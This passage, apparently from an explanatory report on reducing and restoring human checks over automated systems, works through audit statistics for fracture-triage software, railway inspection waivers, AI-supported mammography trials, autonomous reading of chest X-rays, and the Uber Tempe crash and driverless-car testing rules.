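AI agents raise the same problem, because a user who is asked for permission at every step may soon approve requests without reading them. One proposed answer is to require fewer approvals as the agent builds up a good record, while keeping them for actions that are risky or hard to undo. Many products already ask before risky actions, but relaxing approvals according to measured performance is still mostly an idea. Users are already relaxing them informally. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found that experienced users let its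 agents act without approval more often than new users do, though they also interrupt the agents more often.

### How long an audit takes to notice a change

Suppose the software normally misses a fracture in 0.2% of the cases it clears, and that rate doubles to 0.4%. In an audit of 5,000 cleared cases, the hospital would expect 10 misses at the normal rate and 20 at the doubled rate. Both numbers vary by chance, so the hospital needs an alarm level between them. An alarm set at 16 misses would go off wrongly in about 5% of audits when the rate is normal, and would detect the doubling about 84% of the time.

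Auditing 5,000 cases at 30 a day takes 167 days. In that time, the software would clear about 100,000 cases and miss about 400 fractures, 200 more than normal. The next table compares other ways of collecting the same amount of evidence.

| Method | Days needed | Extra misses in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 30 cases a day | 167 | 200 |
| Audit of 30 cases a day that scored just below the cut-off | 77 | 92 |
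| Records of patients who come back | 39 | 47 |
| Random audit of 200 cases a day | 25 | 30 |

The audit of 200 cases a day needs one more reviewer on duty, but the targeted audit needs no extra staff because it samples cases where misses are more common. The figure for the targeted audit comes from the San Francisco mammograms, where radiologists found a cancer about 2.2 times as often among images just below a cut-off of 0.05 as among all the images below it. The method works only if the new misses are also near the cut-off. If the software starts giving very low scores to one kind of fracture, a targeted audit could miss the problem completely, so the hospital should keep part of its sample random.

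The figure for returning patients assumes that a third of those with a missed fracture come back within two weeks and that somebody records the mistake. At the normal rate, the hospital would learn of ten misses from 25 days of cases, after waiting two more weeks for the last patients to return. Counting returning patients takes no extra reading. But the count also rises if a nearby clinic closes and more patients return to the hospital, and it leaves out people whose fractures heal unnoticed.

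These figures assume that the auditor finds every miss in her sample. If she found only 61%, as the San Francisco radiologists did with low-scoring images, the audit of 30 cases a day would take about 273 days.

Larger changes show up sooner. If the miss rate rose fivefold, to 1%, an alarm set at four misses in 600 cases would detect the rise about 85% of the time, after 20 days.

A hospital can also get an earlier warning by accepting more false alarms. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each 167-day period, it would have one about every nine years. If it instead counted 2,500 cases at a time and raised the alarm at seven misses, it would detect a doubling of the miss rate 87% of the time within 83 days and have a false alarm about once a year. This seems worthwhile because a false alarm means a few weeks of extra reading, while a late alarm leaves more patients with untreated fractures.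 These rates assume that the hospital checks the total once at the end of each period, not every week.

### Drift and software updates

Accuracy can change while the software stays the same. *Evaluation and Monitoring* separates three causes of this drift.

- Covariate drift is a change in the cases. If a hospital starts treating patients from a large nursing home, its software will read more X-rays of old and brittle bones.
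- Concept drift is a change in how the software's inputs relate to the right answer. The COVID-19 pandemic caused it in many medical models, because the patients and their treatment no longer resembled those in the older data. More data from before the pandemic would not have corrected the models.
- A data pipeline failure is a change in another system that alters what the software receives. A hospital might change a setting in its records system, for example. This has a definite technical cause and is easier to repair, but staff can overlook it because the software keeps producing results.

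The software's confidence may not fall in any of these cases, so the hospital has to look for drift itself. If the software normally refers 400 of 1,000 cases a day, chance alone moves that count by about 15 in either direction. A jump to 450 would stand out the next morning, long before an audit could detect anything. A doubled miss rate would not stand out, because it adds only about one missed fracture a day. The hospital should therefore watch the referral count for sudden faults and use audits to find faults that barely change the count.

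It can also run a fixed set of old images through the software every morning. Different answers to the same images would suggest that somebody had changed the software or its settings, though this test can't detect a change in the patients.

A software update can improve accuracy overall while making it worse for some patients. The safest approach is to run the new version silently while the old one stays in use. During the referral stage, this provides useful evidence with almost no extra work, because a reviewer has already read every case that the old version refers. The new version can add a miss only by clearing one of those cases, so the hospital can count how many of the referred cases it would have cleared were fractures. To find out whether the new version also catches fractures that the old one missed, a radiologist would have to read the cases that only the new version refers.

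If the comparison goes well, the hospital can switch versions and temporarily audit more cases. A major change, such as starting to use the software on children's X-rays, should prompt a return to full review, since the old record contains no evidence about children.

None of this is possible unless the hospital knows the tool has been updated. In the United States, a supplier can agree planned changes to a medical device with the Food and Drug Administration in advance, including what would trigger retraining and how low performance may fall. The hospital's contract should still require notice of each update. Tools built on another company's language model need particular care, because that model may change unpredictably. Inagaki gives this as a reason Recidiviz never stops human evaluation.

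### Fewer visual inspections on American railways

American railway regulators have set numerical conditions for reducing human checks and restoring them. Federal rules require inspectors to look over busy track twice a week. Many railways also run trains with lasers and other sensors that measure the distance between the rails, their alignment and their height. This technology need not involve AI, but the staffing question is much the same.

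In 2018, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) began approving trials that combined automated measurement with fewer visual inspections. It let BNSF, a large freight railway, extend its trial to more routes in 2021 but refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern in 2022. A working group of the agency's safety advisory committee met 11 times to review the trials but could not reach a consensus.

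In April 2025, the freight railways' trade association asked the regulator to let railways cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports the railways' claim that safety had improved in trials with twice-monthly inspections. The regulator had concluded only that the trials showed potential safety benefits from automated measurement. Several of the railways had never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their trials could not test a reduction.

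The agency's decision of December 2025 allows one visual inspection a week instead of two, for five years, on these main conditions:

- The railway measures its main track and sidings automatically at least once a month.
- A qualified person reviews the measurements, and staff verify every defect on site.
- The railway protects trains from each defect within 24 hours of that review, and from severe defects immediately.
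- Each group of lines has no more than 2.0 defects, and no more than 0.1 severe defects, per 100 miles tested.
- If a group exceeds either limit, inspectors return to the normal schedule the following week and keep to it until both figures are back within the limits.
- The railway reports its results every month and any derailment within 24 hours.

A defect here is a fault in the track's geometry that requires trains to slow down by at least one speed class, and a severe defect requires a drop of two or more. The trade association wanted railways to be required to restore inspections only after two consecutive bad months, but the agency decided that this did not adequately counter the risk of derailment.

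A group with less than 1,000 miles of tested track exceeds the limit on severe defects after a single one. CSX, another large freight railway, planned to start with more than 4,500 miles of track, according to FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*. As one group, those lines could have four severe defects and keep the reduced schedule, but a fifth would return all 4,500 miles to two inspections a week. If the track were split into nine groups of 500 miles, each severe defect would return only its own group to that schedule. Railways choose their own groups but can change them only once a year.

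Railways might also try to improve their figures without repairing anything. A defect is a fault too large for the track's speed limit, so a railway could lower the limit just before the measuring train arrived and raise it afterwards. The agency explicitly prohibits this.

These limits measure the condition of the track, not the accuracy of the equipment. If the sensors can't detect a cracked component, it isn't counted, and the line may look safe. The track workers' union says automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects, as Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports. The trade association says in FreightWaves that the technology has cut geometry defects by 90% in some cases. Both claims could be true, because the union is counting all defects and the association only those the equipment measures. Each side has a stake in the result, since inspectors could lose their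 jobs and railways would save money. The remaining weekly inspection is therefore an important check for defects the equipment misses.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) presents the program as a way to collect data. The Federal Railroad Administration will consider further reductions in inspections after the first year. If a railway keeps its usual inspections, however, the agency will not accept its data as evidence that fewer would be safe.

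According to the union, Norfolk Southern's track near Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the new rules on 2 August 2026. Trains derailed there on 11 August and 23 October. The railway told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region. If that is true, fewer inspections did not cause the derailments, but a year without derailments would not have shown that fewer inspections were safe either. Similarly, if a hospital has permission to move to referral but keeps reading everything, its results can't show whether referral is safe.

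### Restoring checks, and the people who do them

Staff should be able to restore checks without waiting for a meeting. *Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends writing down, before launch, how large a drop in performance will take the system offline and which data failures will suspend it automatically. Staff should also renew the system's approval at set intervals, so that it doesn't keep running without review.

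How many checks to restore depends on what went wrong. If the extra misses all come from one new scanner, the hospital can return that scanner's images to full review and keep the reduced checks for the rest. If nobody knows the cause, all cases should return to full review. If results are appearing on the wrong patients' records, full review isn't enough, and the hospital should switch the software off.

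Returning to reduced checks should be harder than restoring full ones. A railway may cut inspections again as soon as its defect figures are back within the limits, which makes sense if workers have repaired the track. With software, a good month after a bad one may be luck, so the requirement in *Safe-SDL* to find the cause and verify the repair is a better fit. The hospital can also return to reduced checks gradually. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused internal use of one of its models and then restored limited access with added monitoring.

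A return to full review works only if the hospital still has enough reviewers. Reading all 1,000 cases takes ten people a day, while referral with an audit sample takes five and audit alone takes one. The hospital can change its rules quickly, but a new radiologist needs years of training, and an experienced one may have to work a notice period at another job first. The reviewers who stayed may also be out of practice.

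The conditions for American railways require a railway to restore inspections within a week or so, but not to keep enough inspectors to do it. In 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration proposed a rule that would have required railways to ensure that automated inspections did not eliminate jobs, according to *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*. Whatever its other merits, such a rule would help to keep inspectors available.

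The hospital should also consider how long its audit takes before setting the date on which reviewers leave. If five reviewers leave when referral begins, an audit of 30 cases a day is unlikely to reveal a doubled miss rate until more than five months later. It would be safer to move them to other work in the hospital and have each spend one day a week on audits. At 100 cases a day each, they would add 500 audits a week to the usual 210, and the hospital would reach the 5,000 cases it needs in seven weeks instead of 24. This costs about as much as one full-time post and keeps all five practised at reviewing cases. If the audit results stay within the set limits, the hospital can then shrink the team by not replacing everyone who retires or moves away.

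## Medical images, where some human readings have been removed

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree, or both see something suspicious, a group usually discusses the images and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian paper from January 2026, notes that double reading improves accuracy but takes a lot of time from specialists who are in short supply. More than 99% of the women have no cancer, so the second reading is an obvious step to remove if software can replace it.

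The best check on whether removing human readings is safe is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled mammogram. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those that screening finds. Some have grown since the last mammogram, but radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20% to 30% of interval cancers on that mammogram, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Sweden invites most women aged 40 to 74 for screening every 18 months to two years. A programme has to wait two years to count interval cancers, but the count includes those that both the software and the radiologists missed.

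### One reader instead of two in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran at four Swedish sites. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial program that scores each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more.

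This reduced the number of readings by 44%. The reduction could not have exceeded 50%, because a radiologist still read every examination at least once.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the results after two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the counts that ecancer published.

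| | With AI, mostly one reader | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that the AI arrangement would pass if it raised the interval cancer rate by less than 20%. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so it narrowly passed. ecancer and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* both correctly report a 12% reduction among these women, but the difference is only 11 cancers. If the two arrangements were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about 41% of trials. The result is good evidence that removing most second readings did no great harm, but it only weakly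 suggests that doing so reduced interval cancers.

The higher sensitivity should also be interpreted with caution. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening round would have found anyway, and those women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Some may be due to chance. Each of these would raise sensitivity, which is the share of diagnosed cancers that screening found. If AI mostly brings diagnoses forward, radiologists should find more cancers in the comparison group than in the AI group at the next round.

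MASAI shows that one radiologist with Transpara can replace two without it for most women, but not that a programme can do without radiologists. At least one radiologist read every examination, and the trial did not measure how many of the 338 cancers the software would have caught alone. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The trial also can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks, so a hospital that used the scores to assign readings but didn't use the marks couldn't count on the same results.

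The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, points out these limitations in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), although he thinks the results could change how screening programmes work.

Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that there is "a rather low bar to get started", since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. Experience in Britain suggests that setting it up correctly is harder. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) describes a British programme that first used the supplier's standard cut-off, which would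 have recalled 48.3% of women. Local calibration brought the recall rate down to 13.0%, but it roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. Lång told ecancer that programmes should introduce AI cautiously and keep monitoring it.

### Two readers and a safety net in Germany

In PRAIM, a study within Germany's national screening programme, two radiologists still read every mammogram but could use software called Vara to help. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes two ways Vara helped.

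The software tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal, and radiologists saw the tag in their worklist before they opened the images. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious examinations. The radiologist first read these without any marks, and if she called one normal, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. This should limit automation bias because she reached her own conclusion before seeing the software's result, a protection the normal tag doesn't give because she sees it before the images.

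Radiologists chose for each examination whether to open it in Vara's viewer or in their usual one, so women were not randomly assigned to AI. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two readers used Vara's viewer. The researchers learned during the study that some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal in Vara's viewer, which listed them together for quick reading, and then switched to their old software for the rest. They did this because, for a time, Vara's viewer couldn't enlarge all four images of a patient at once, and because marks made in one viewer did not display properly in the other when colleagues met to discuss a case.

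As a result, the AI group contained too many easy cases. Vara had tagged 59.4% of the examinations in that group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the group without AI. The paper calls this "reading behavior bias" and corrects for it by giving more weight to the kinds of examination that radiologists read about equally often with and without AI.

Before the correction, radiologists had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the other, a gain of about 8%. After the correction, the figures were 6.7 and 5.7, a gain of 17.6%. An upward correction makes sense because the AI group had started with fewer suspicious cases. The team also ran the same calculation on a comparison in which AI could have made no difference, and the result was 0.8%, close to the expected zero. But the confidence interval for that check ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several percentage points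 could remain.

Ciurescu and colleagues suspect that studies without random assignment make AI look better than it is, and single out PRAIM because its radiologists opted in. That is a fair reason to put more trust in MASAI, which was randomized. But it doesn't show that PRAIM's gain is too high, since MASAI found a larger gain of 29%.

In Germany, ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. These abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts and sometimes never do, so the study doesn't show how many women benefited from the extra diagnoses.

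The safety net alert appeared in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists changed their reading in 1,077 of these, and 204 of those women had cancer. According to the paper, screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be slightly too strong, because another radiologist also read each examination and might have flagged it. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only longer follow-up will show how often they were right.

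### What readers found among the "normal" mammograms

Radiologists in the AI group also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that Vara had tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each examination. Reading them all once would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found, and each examination was read twice. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 of these women for further tests, so about 94 healthy women had a false alarm for every cancer found.

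Those figures are a good argument for leaving such images unread, but 20 is probably not the full number of cancers. In the group without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that Vara would have tagged as normal, or one in about 4,300. At that rate, radiologists would have found 36 in the AI group. They may have looked less carefully after seeing the tag, since half of the readings of tagged examinations took 16 seconds or less. Or they may have switched to their old viewer when an image worried them, which would have moved those cancers into the other group. Chance could also explain part of the difference, because the numbers are small.

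The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer examinations, and the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower than with standard reading. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher, almost the same gain as with a human reading. However, the calculation counts only cancers found at screening. The researchers followed women for as little as 200 days, so they can't tell how many interval cancers would have appeared among those whose images went unread.

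### A trial of leaving mammograms unread

A Spanish trial published in March 2026 tested this arrangement. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how researchers in Córdoba used the same version of Transpara as MASAI on 31,301 women. Under the AI plan, the software alone cleared examinations that scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Every examination also had the usual two readings without AI, so the researchers could compare both plans on the same examinations and no woman depended on the software alone.

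The software cleared 19,917 examinations. This left 22,768 human readings instead of 62,602, a reduction of 63.6%. The AI plan found 228 cancers, compared with 198 under standard reading.

The AI approach also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. This relative increase of nearly 15% exceeded the 5% allowed by the trial's non-inferiority standard, although Allegretto writes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate met the standard. About 220 more women had to come back for tests, and about 30 more were diagnosed with cancer. The extra recalls produced roughly as many false alarms per cancer as ordinary screening, so a programme might well accept them, but it would have to acknowledge them openly as a drawback.

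Standard reading found 11 cancers among the examinations that the software had cleared, or about one in 1,800. Nine of them were in women who had tomosynthesis, a scan that combines X-rays from several angles into thin slices. The published percentages imply that the software cleared roughly 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations and 10,800 ordinary mammograms, so about one in 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations had a known cancer, compared with one in 5,400 cleared mammograms. The overall detection rate for tomosynthesis still barely changed, because the AI plan found other cancers that standard reading had missed. A hospital that looked only at the overall rate would not see that its unread examinations were several times riskier on one type of machine.

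The 11 cancers include only those that human readers found, as in the calculation of the net false omission rate. The trial could not count interval cancers separately for each plan, because every woman had both. A programme could learn those numbers only by leaving some women's images unread by humans and following those women for two years, which would be harder to justify than MASAI was.

The researchers think programmes would need additional quality checks if radiologists no longer saw a large share of the images, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. For instance, a radiologist who reads a mammogram for cancer can also notice that it is blurred or leaves out part of the breast, and nobody would notice these faults in the unread images.

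An earlier Swedish study had already suggested that software could replace human readers, with AuntMinnie reporting in 2023 that AI alone had matched two radiologists. Ciurescu and colleagues nevertheless conclude from 26 studies that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader or to sort examinations, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. Their review, published in September 2026, covers research only up to the end of 2025, so it includes neither the final MASAI results nor the Córdoba trial. These new results strengthen the case for removing the second reader. The Córdoba trial also adds encouraging evidence for removing both readers, but that evidence covers only cancers that people can find, not those they miss. Much larger randomised trials of AI in screening are under way, including one with 150,000 women in Norway and one with 400,000 in the United States.

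### Clearing chest X-rays without a reader

Software that clears mammograms has to rule out one disease, but software that clears chest X-rays has to rule out pneumonia, tumours, collapsed lungs, heart failure, broken ribs and many other conditions.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies of software that sorts normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The software's combined sensitivity was 97.8%. The share of X-rays it could clear without a radiologist ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, too wide a range to be much use for planning. The next table shows where the range comes from, using the review's counts for four of the studies.

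| Where the X-rays came from | Share abnormal | Share cleared | Sensitivity | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British hospitals | 85% | 15.0% | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| Danish hospitals | 72% | 8.5% | 99.1% | 7.7% |
| Visa health checks in the United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 71.5% | 96.2% | 0.08% |
| Sites across India | 0.3% | 99.8% | 66.7% | 0.10% |

(The review gives 28.0% as the share cleared in Denmark, but that seems to be the share of *normal* X-rays that the software cleared. Its own counts show 130 cleared out of 1,529.)

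The Indian software cleared nearly all the X-rays because nearly all were normal, but it still missed a third of the abnormal ones. The British software missed very few abnormal X-rays, but it could clear hardly any because so few were normal enough. Software can replace most human readings in routine checks of healthy patients. In a hospital it replaces far fewer, and a larger share of the X-rays it clears are abnormal, although many of those abnormalities may be minor.

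Vasilev and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as low, yet they conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. They rely heavily on a Moscow study of 575,549 X-rays that several of them also carried out. The software cleared 54.8% of these, and the review reports a sensitivity of 99.9% with no false alarms. No false alarms in more than 300,000 normal X-rays would be extraordinary. More likely, the review counted every X-ray the software did not clear as truly abnormal, which would make 45% of a screening population abnormal. The same paper gives the usual figure as 1% to 20%. If only 1% of the X-rays were abnormal, the 290 abnormal ones that the software cleared would mean a sensitivity of about 95%.

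Hospitals can raise sensitivity by lowering the score at which the software calls an X-ray abnormal, but the software then clears fewer normal ones. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite studies in which software tuned for autonomous use had a sensitivity above 99% and a specificity of only 28% to 67%. Out of 500 normal X-rays, the software would clear 335 at a specificity of 67%. At 28%, it would clear 140, and the other 360 would go to a radiologist labelled as possibly abnormal. Nash and colleagues warn that such labels could sway the radiologist and lead to unnecessary tests.

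### Nobody has agreed what "normal" means

An 80-year-old with chronic lung disease has a very different chest X-ray from a healthy 25-year-old, even if it shows nothing new. After an operation, a surgeon expects some changes and needs to know only about the others. Software that reports all these long-standing or expected changes as abnormal will clear few X-rays of elderly or recently treated patients. It would clear more if it ignored them, but it might also miss something that matters.

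Studies differ in what they count as a normal X-ray. One study that Nash and colleagues cite counted an X-ray as normal only if it had no abnormal findings, including long-standing changes and harmless variations in anatomy, and had a separate category, "unremarkable", for minor findings. The studies that Vasilev and colleagues pooled used lists of between nine and 75 abnormalities, and some did not report how many they used. The pooled sensitivity of 97.8% therefore averages results based on different definitions of an abnormal X-ray.

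Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to settle a definition before hospitals use such software, and they want manufacturers to disclose the one they used. Until then, if a hospital compares two products by the share of X-rays they clear, any difference may only reflect different definitions.

### Why a person still has to sign in Britain

The company Oxipit has a European CE mark for software that reports chest X-rays by itself when they show no abnormality. A CE mark means that a product meets the European requirements for sale, but national rules can still require a person to carry out certain steps of a patient's care.

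According to Nash and colleagues, Britain's Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require every X-ray examination to have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator, and require the final signatory of the report to be a human operator. Autonomous reporting is therefore illegal at present, however accurate the software is.

The report is also a clinical evaluation, so it must cover what the result means for this patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal, and software that processes only the image would not have that history. This is the best argument for the rule, but it applies less to a healthy person having a routine check. Software could also process the doctor's request, but someone would then have to test how well it does that.

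The rule ensures that a person signs off, but not that they read the image carefully. The German reading times suggest that people read faster when software has marked an image as normal.

A hospital would also need radiologists for patients who refuse fully automated readings, because the UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people opt out of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Many patients could refuse. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported its autonomous use.

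A shortage of staff creates pressure to change the rule. Nash and colleagues put the shortfall of British radiologists at 30%, with about 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. A patient whose X-ray shows a tumour but goes unread for a month is also at risk, so keeping the signature can make patients less safe as well as costing money. Nash and colleagues propose that hospitals, regulators, manufacturers and patients agree what standard the software must meet before the law changes. They also think nobody has settled whether the manufacturer or the hospital would be responsible for an error.

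### The images that remain

As in the invented hospital, removing the easy images reduces the number of images more than it reduces reading time. In the German study, radiologists spent an average of 67 seconds on examinations not tagged as normal and 39 seconds on those that were. If nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, radiologists in the AI group would have had 59% fewer examinations to read but would have spent only 46% less time reading.

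Cancer also becomes much more common among the examinations that radiologists still read. In Córdoba, radiologists found cancer in about one of every 158 examinations under standard reading, and in one of every 50 that they read under the AI plan.

Nash and colleagues expect this to make the work harder. Radiologists would face one subtle or complicated case after another, which would tire them and make mistakes more likely. They would also see fewer normal images, which help them stay confident about calling an image normal. These worries are reasonable, but the paper offers little direct evidence for them. The experiments by Wolfe and Evans partly contradict them, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Radiologists might both miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms. The Córdoba results fit that pattern, although Transpara's marks could also have produced it.

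Taking normal images out of the daily list creates a different problem for trainees, who learn what disease looks like partly by seeing images of thousands of people who don't have it. Some radiologists also find it harder to be sure that an X-ray is normal than to spot something wrong. Nash and colleagues suggest giving trainees selected normal images to study, or having them report on some that the software has already cleared. They also suggest giving radiologists more frequent breaks and putting some normal images back into the daily list.

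A random audit sample can supply some of those images, but not enough to restore the old mix. In the invented hospital, it adds only 30 cleared cases a day to the 400 referred ones. Radiologists may read audit cases differently if they can identify them, so the hospital should mix them in without a label.

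## Driverless vehicles, where the person in the car is removed

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a driverless car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

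| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 45 mph (72 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but does not identify her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, with a clear view of the road ahead | Still looking down |
| 2.0 | Reaches the last point at which full braking would stop it in time | Still looking down |
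| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds back the brakes | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at about 39 mph | Starts to steer away |

The software classified the woman at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, so that the car wouldn't brake violently for false alarms. In a real emergency, the safety driver was supposed to act during that second.

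Volvo's emergency braking might have saved the woman, but Uber had switched it off because Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of her path, assuming that the braking system's sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

### How Uber supervised its safety drivers

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It said a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars. But the driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague sat beside her to notice a hazard or complain if she used a phone.

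The safety driver had completed at least three weeks of training that covered pedestrians crossing in unexpected places. She had driven this route 73 times with the system on, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance. Yet her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. Attention fades during long periods of monitoring even when people are trying, so a company can't rely on training and a rule against phones.

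Uber had a camera pointing at the driver but rarely checked the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule, usually after somebody had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched this driver's recordings before the crash. Uber's Tempe centre had 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors. With about 16 drivers each, supervisors could have watched ten minutes of video per driver in less than three hours a week.

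The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits this case only partly. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to react, so this driver had the controls and enough time to prevent the death. But Uber had chosen to depend on the driver's attention, removed the colleague who could have helped her stay alert, and seldom checked whether she was.

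When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system sent an immediate alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

### Four jobs and the seconds before a crash

Companies use several names for the people who oversee driverless cars, but what those people can do depends on which controls they have.

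| Job | Where the person is | What the person can do in the last few seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | In the driver's seat | Brake or steer, if already watching the road |
| In-car monitor | Usually in the front passenger seat | Order the car to stop, but not steer around an obstacle |
| Remote driver | At a distant set of driving controls | Brake or steer after a network delay, if already watching that car |
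| Remote assistant | At a screen, answering requests from many cars | Almost nothing |

In Tempe, a safety driver who first saw the woman as the car left the curve would have had 1.9 seconds to react and brake fully. A person monitoring the car from inside with a stop button would have had no more time, and the car might have taken longer to stop if the button made it brake gently. A remote driver would have had 1.4 seconds if sending the video and returning the command took half a second in total.

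A remote assistant could not have helped, because the car would first have had to detect a problem and request help. Remote assistants are useful when a car has stopped safely, for instance behind a lorry blocking the lane. An assistant might confirm that the lorry is parked and suggest a way around it, but the car still drives itself. A company that replaces safety drivers with remote assistants therefore relies on the car alone to avoid sudden collisions.

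### California's 50,000 miles

California requires companies to test with a safety driver before they test without one. Under rules the state adopted in April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase before it can apply to run a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles in each phase. The company must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe, and do more testing after certain changes.

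Robotaxi companies also need permission from California's Public Utilities Commission. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged.

If a vehicle drives 50,000 miles without a particular event, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the event happens less than about once every 16,700 miles. For a heavy truck driven 500,000 miles, the figure is about once every 167,000 miles. The DMV's announcement sets no limit on crashes, so completing the distance may not show even that much.

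American drivers had a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles in 2013, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND. The next table applies the rule of three to three of the report's rates.

| Event | Human drivers' average | Miles without the event needed to show a lower rate | Multiple of 50,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | One per 526,000 miles | 1.6 million | 32 |
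| Reported injury | One per 1.3 million miles | 3.9 million | 78 |
| Death | One per 92 million miles | 275 million | 5,500 |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

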